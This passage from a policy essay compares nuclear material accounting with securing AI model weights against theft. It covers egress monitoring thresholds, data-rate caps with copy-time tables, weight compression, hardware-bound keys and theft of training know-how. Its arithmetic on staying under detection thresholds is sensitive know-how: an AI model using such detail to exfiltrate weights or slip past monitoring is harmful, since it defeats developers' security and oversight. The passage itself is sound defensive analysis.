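Each inspector is another insider whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. A service that can't recruit an engineer might try an underpaid official or a junior auditor who visits twice a year. Inspectors should therefore have only the access their job requires, which never includes the ability to copy the weights. For example, an inspector can check whether copying the weights requires two people's approval by watching an employee try to do it alone.

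The inspection records are the larger danger. A report of a successful mock attack explains how to steal a model, and it stays accurate until the developer fixes the fault. Given the break-in at CISA's store of chemical security plans, inspectors would do better to leave such reports with the developer and take away only the outcome, a general list of required repairs, and the deadline for each.

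Secrecy also gives a developer an excuse to refuse an inspector's awkward requests. To prevent that, the law could let the developer decide where an inspector reads a document, but not whether the inspector may read it. A court or a cleared official could settle disputes within days.

All of this gets worse if one firm audits all six companies. That firm would have the widest experience, but its staff would know the weak points of every leading American model. A regulator could require a separate team for each developer and let the teams share methods but not findings. Some useful comparisons would be lost, since an auditor who found a fault at Google couldn't warn OpenAI directly. A cleared official could pass on the warning without saying where the fault was found.

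## What changes when the stolen thing is a copy

If someone steals plutonium from a nuclear plant, a careful stocktake can reveal the theft even if the guards and alarms fail, and the police can look for the missing material. A developer still has its weights after a thief has copied them, so it can't rely on a stocktake or a search for missing material.

### How a nuclear plant notices a loss

Part 74 of the NRC's rules requires licensees to keep accounts of their nuclear material. To do this, a fuel plant has to weigh and sample powders, liquids and scrap, and every measurement has some error.

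The main figure is the inventory difference, the amount in the books minus the amount staff find. The definitions in eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, give the formula:

inventory difference = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 400 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, receives 300 and ships 280. The books show 420 kilograms, but staff find only 419.5. The missing 500 grams could have been stolen, could be stuck in a pipe, or could be a measurement error.

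The licensee estimates the standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that measurement error alone would produce. eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*, which covers the most dangerous material, requires the licensee to investigate any difference that exceeds both three times the standard error and a fixed amount, which is 300 grams for uranium-235 and 200 grams for plutonium. With a standard error of 150 grams, the plant would have to investigate anything above 450 grams, including the missing 500. If the standard error were 200 grams, the threshold would rise to 600 grams and the plant would not have to investigate the loss.

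Larger measurement errors would therefore help a thief, so the rules also limit them. The standard error must stay below 0.1 percent of the "active inventory", which is roughly the sum of the opening stock, the closing stock and everything that moved in or out. In this example, the active inventory is about 1,400 kilograms, which allows a standard error of almost 1.4 kilograms and a threshold of almost 4.2, so a theft of three kilograms could stay below the threshold.

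The licensee must take inventory at least every six months. That is too infrequent to catch a thief who is still transporting the material, so the licensee also tests each stage of production. For easily carried material that can be used directly in a bomb, the test must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a sudden loss of five weighted kilograms within three working days. Staff also look for patterns across many tests, since a small loss every week may never set off an alarm. Reported losses usually turn out to be measurement or bookkeeping errors.

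The accounts must make it possible to detect false records, even if they were falsified by a senior employee or by an accountant working with a colleague who also has a role in physical security. The people who keep the accounts must be independent of production. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed overhaul of June 2026 mainly concerns other parts of its rules.

### Nothing is missing

If a thief copies a two-terabyte file of weights, the developer still has two terabytes, so the inventory difference is zero no matter how precisely it is measured. A seal on a container of uranium breaks when someone opens it, but reading a file leaves no mark on it. A checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, can reveal changes to the weights but not copying.

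A thief who sells stolen plutonium no longer has it, and the total amount stays the same, but a thief can sell stolen model weights to ten buyers and still keep a copy. The nuclear convention's duty to return recovered material is useful because police can weigh what they find and work out how much is still missing. If they seize a drive containing model weights, they can't tell whether it is the only copy.

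A developer that publishes weights on purpose likewise can't withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that anyone can then pass on copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

Some thieves would still have reasons to keep a stolen model to themselves. An intelligence service that published it would also be giving it to its rivals. So one theft doesn't necessarily give everyone the model, and finding the thief may still be worthwhile. But the developer would be relying on the thief to keep the model private out of self-interest, and to secure it better than the developer did.

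Nuclear accountants who discover a loss after three days can still help the police recover the material, but a developer has to notice the theft of model weights before the copying is finished.

### Counting what leaves

The nearest digital equivalent of material accounting is to measure the data going out instead of the stock held. A developer can calculate how much data its answers to customers should contain and compare that with the amount that leaves the computers holding the weights. Suppose the answers should total 40 gigabytes in a day, but a separate recorder on the network measures 65. The other 25 gigabytes might be a backup or a theft. At 25 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 80 days to copy two terabytes.

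As at a nuclear plant, the developer has to allow for ordinary variation. If unexplained traffic normally varies around zero with a standard error of 10 gigabytes a day, an alarm set at three times that, or 30 gigabytes, would miss a thief who takes 25 gigabytes a day. But if the daily errors are independent, the standard error of a 16-day average is only 2.5 gigabytes a day (10 divided by the square root of 16), and a steady 25 would be obvious.

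Developers could adopt the rules on false records almost unchanged. The engineers who manage the weights shouldn't be able to edit the traffic logs, and the people who review the logs shouldn't answer to the team trying to launch the product. A register of authorised copies, which the European code requires, would help the developer notice a lost drive, but it would not list a copy made by a thief.

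### Slowing the copy down

A developer can also cap the rate at which data leaves. A two-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the cap gives the minimum time a thief would need to send it all.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
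| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

How much the delay helps depends on the developer's monitoring. If the monitoring has a 20 percent chance of detecting the copying on any given day, it has a 98 percent chance of detecting it within 18 days (1 − 0.8<sup>18</sup>). It would almost certainly miss copying that took 27 minutes. The 98 percent figure is too high if the monitoring can't detect some kinds of traffic, because it would then miss the same traffic every day.

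A thief may also be able to shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, but only 1.4 terabytes at half a byte. Lower precision usually makes a model somewhat worse, but a thief may accept that. Sending a two-terabyte file shrunk to a quarter of its size would take 4.6 days at 10 megabits per second, and the chance of detection in the first four days would be 59 percent. A developer should therefore base the cap on the smallest version worth stealing.

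A network cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, or protect a second copy on a less secure system. The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines, because a hundred servers limited to 10 megabits per second each can together send a gigabit per second, enough to move the weights in an afternoon.

Tight caps would also choke a large service unless customers' answers went through a separate channel.

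### Weights that run only on approved hardware

Encryption could make a stolen file useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a thief who controls that computer can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing shields the weights while they are in use. A developer can combine it with a system that gives the key only to machines the developer has approved.

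In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a draft standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

1. A machine that wants to run the model asks a "key broker" for a challenge that it can use only once.
2. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the developer requires it, return signed evidence that includes the challenge and a fingerprint of the running software.
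3. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that nobody has revoked them and that the evidence is fresh.
4. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker sends the key in a form that only that software on that machine can open.

A thief with the encrypted file would then also need an approved machine. This would restore some of the advantages of material accounting, because a developer can count its approved machines and tell if one is missing.

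But the system only works if the key stays inside the hardware. A typical key is 32 bytes, so a 10-megabit cap would delay its transfer by less than a thousandth of a second. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an approved chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem. An insider with authority over the conditions could also approve a thief's machine.

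The standard is still a preview for software developers. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 AI chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the software's logic, not the security of real chips. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the field's most important tasks and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. A regulator could reasonably ask developers to work on hardware-bound weights in 2026, but it couldn't treat them as a proven defence against a foreign intelligence service.

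### Weights in use, and the computers a thief needs

Plutonium can sit in a vault for years, but the weights of a popular model are in constant use on many machines, often in several data centres, each with its own staff and suppliers. Pogorelec reports that some customers now insist on running models on infrastructure they control, including clouds that keep data within one country. Two guards can watch a vault door, but nobody can personally supervise every machine that reads the weights, so the developer has to rely on software to enforce its rules.

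The thief also needs computers to run the model. If each AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips just to hold its weights. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent that many. Serving millions of users would take far more. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

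Even so, 25 chips could help a small group find flaws in software. The barrier also falls over time. A 2025 study listed on *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

### Stealing the know-how instead

A rival may not need the weights file if it can learn how the developer made it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. It identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge, based on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts.

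Valuable ideas can be short. A thousand-word description of a training method takes up about 6,000 bytes, which a 10-megabit connection can send in five milliseconds. An employee can also remember it. The experts worried most about human sources, including staff who reveal information in casual conversation or at conferences. Former employees take what they know to their next job.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, whereas a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. However, a thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a training method, and others may discover it independently within weeks.

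The nuclear comparison is weaker here. Governments guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium because someone who knows how a bomb works still needs one of them to build it. But anyone who knows how to train a frontier model and has enough chips can produce new weights. In that respect, chips are closer to plutonium than weights are.

Protecting know-how also disrupts work more than protecting weights does. The main defence is to divide the know-how up so that few people know the whole method, and at the highest levels of security a company might restrict researchers' travel and communication. Researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so these measures could reduce a developer's lead. A law that covers only weights avoids this disruption but leaves know-how open to direct theft. It still gives the know-how some protection, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques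 used to make them.

### Is a lead of a few months worth protecting?

Unlike plutonium, stolen weights lose much of their value once open models catch up. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May, or six months under a stricter test for catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

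For hacking, the lead appears to be longer. In July AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. By October the best open model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew over the summer.

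These figures give sceptics a reasonable case against strict protection. RAND's highest security levels would be expensive and slow down research, and a free open model may match the protected one by the spring. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes investors' existing worry that capable open models will turn AI into a cheap commodity. Open models also provide dangerous help today. Epoch AI reported in October that one of them, GLM-5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. On this view, governments would do better to spend the money on fixing software.

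But a lag in average scores can hide an ability that open models lack almost completely. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test in which models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, which a thief could also do. The results are therefore a better guide to what a thief could do with those models than to what ordinary customers can do.

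The published figures may also understate the lead. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests. It also notes that developers don't always release their best models, so a thief could take a better model than any the developer has released.

AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Four months is long enough to repair a lot of software. If a thief steals one of these models and uses it secretly, the defenders lose that time without knowing it, and the thief has enough time to attack the software.

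A developer whose model is stolen also regains its lead with each new generation of models, as Mozilla observes. One theft might let a rival catch up for a few months, whereas a spy who stayed inside the company could help the rival keep up for years. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That is roughly how much time Chinese developers could gain if a Chinese agency stole the latest American model for them.

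The short lead is therefore a better argument for concentrating protection in the first months than for abandoning it. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for 45 days before release, and open models match it 120 days after release. A thief who gets the weights on the first day has a 165-day advantage over everyone relying on open models. A thief who gets them 90 days after release has a 30-day advantage. Capping all outgoing data at about 1.1 megabits per second would make copying two terabytes take the full 165 days, so the file, unlike stolen plutonium, would have lost most of its value by the time the thief had it.

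Developers could relax protection of a model's weights once open models match its overall capabilities, as the European code already allows, provided the open models also match its specific dangerous capabilities. Spent nuclear fuel, by contrast, needs more protection over time because it becomes easier to steal as its radiation fades.

A regulator also shouldn't assume that open models will always catch up in four months. If a government banned open releases of the most dangerous models, or their developers chose to hold them back, stolen weights could stay valuable for years. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.
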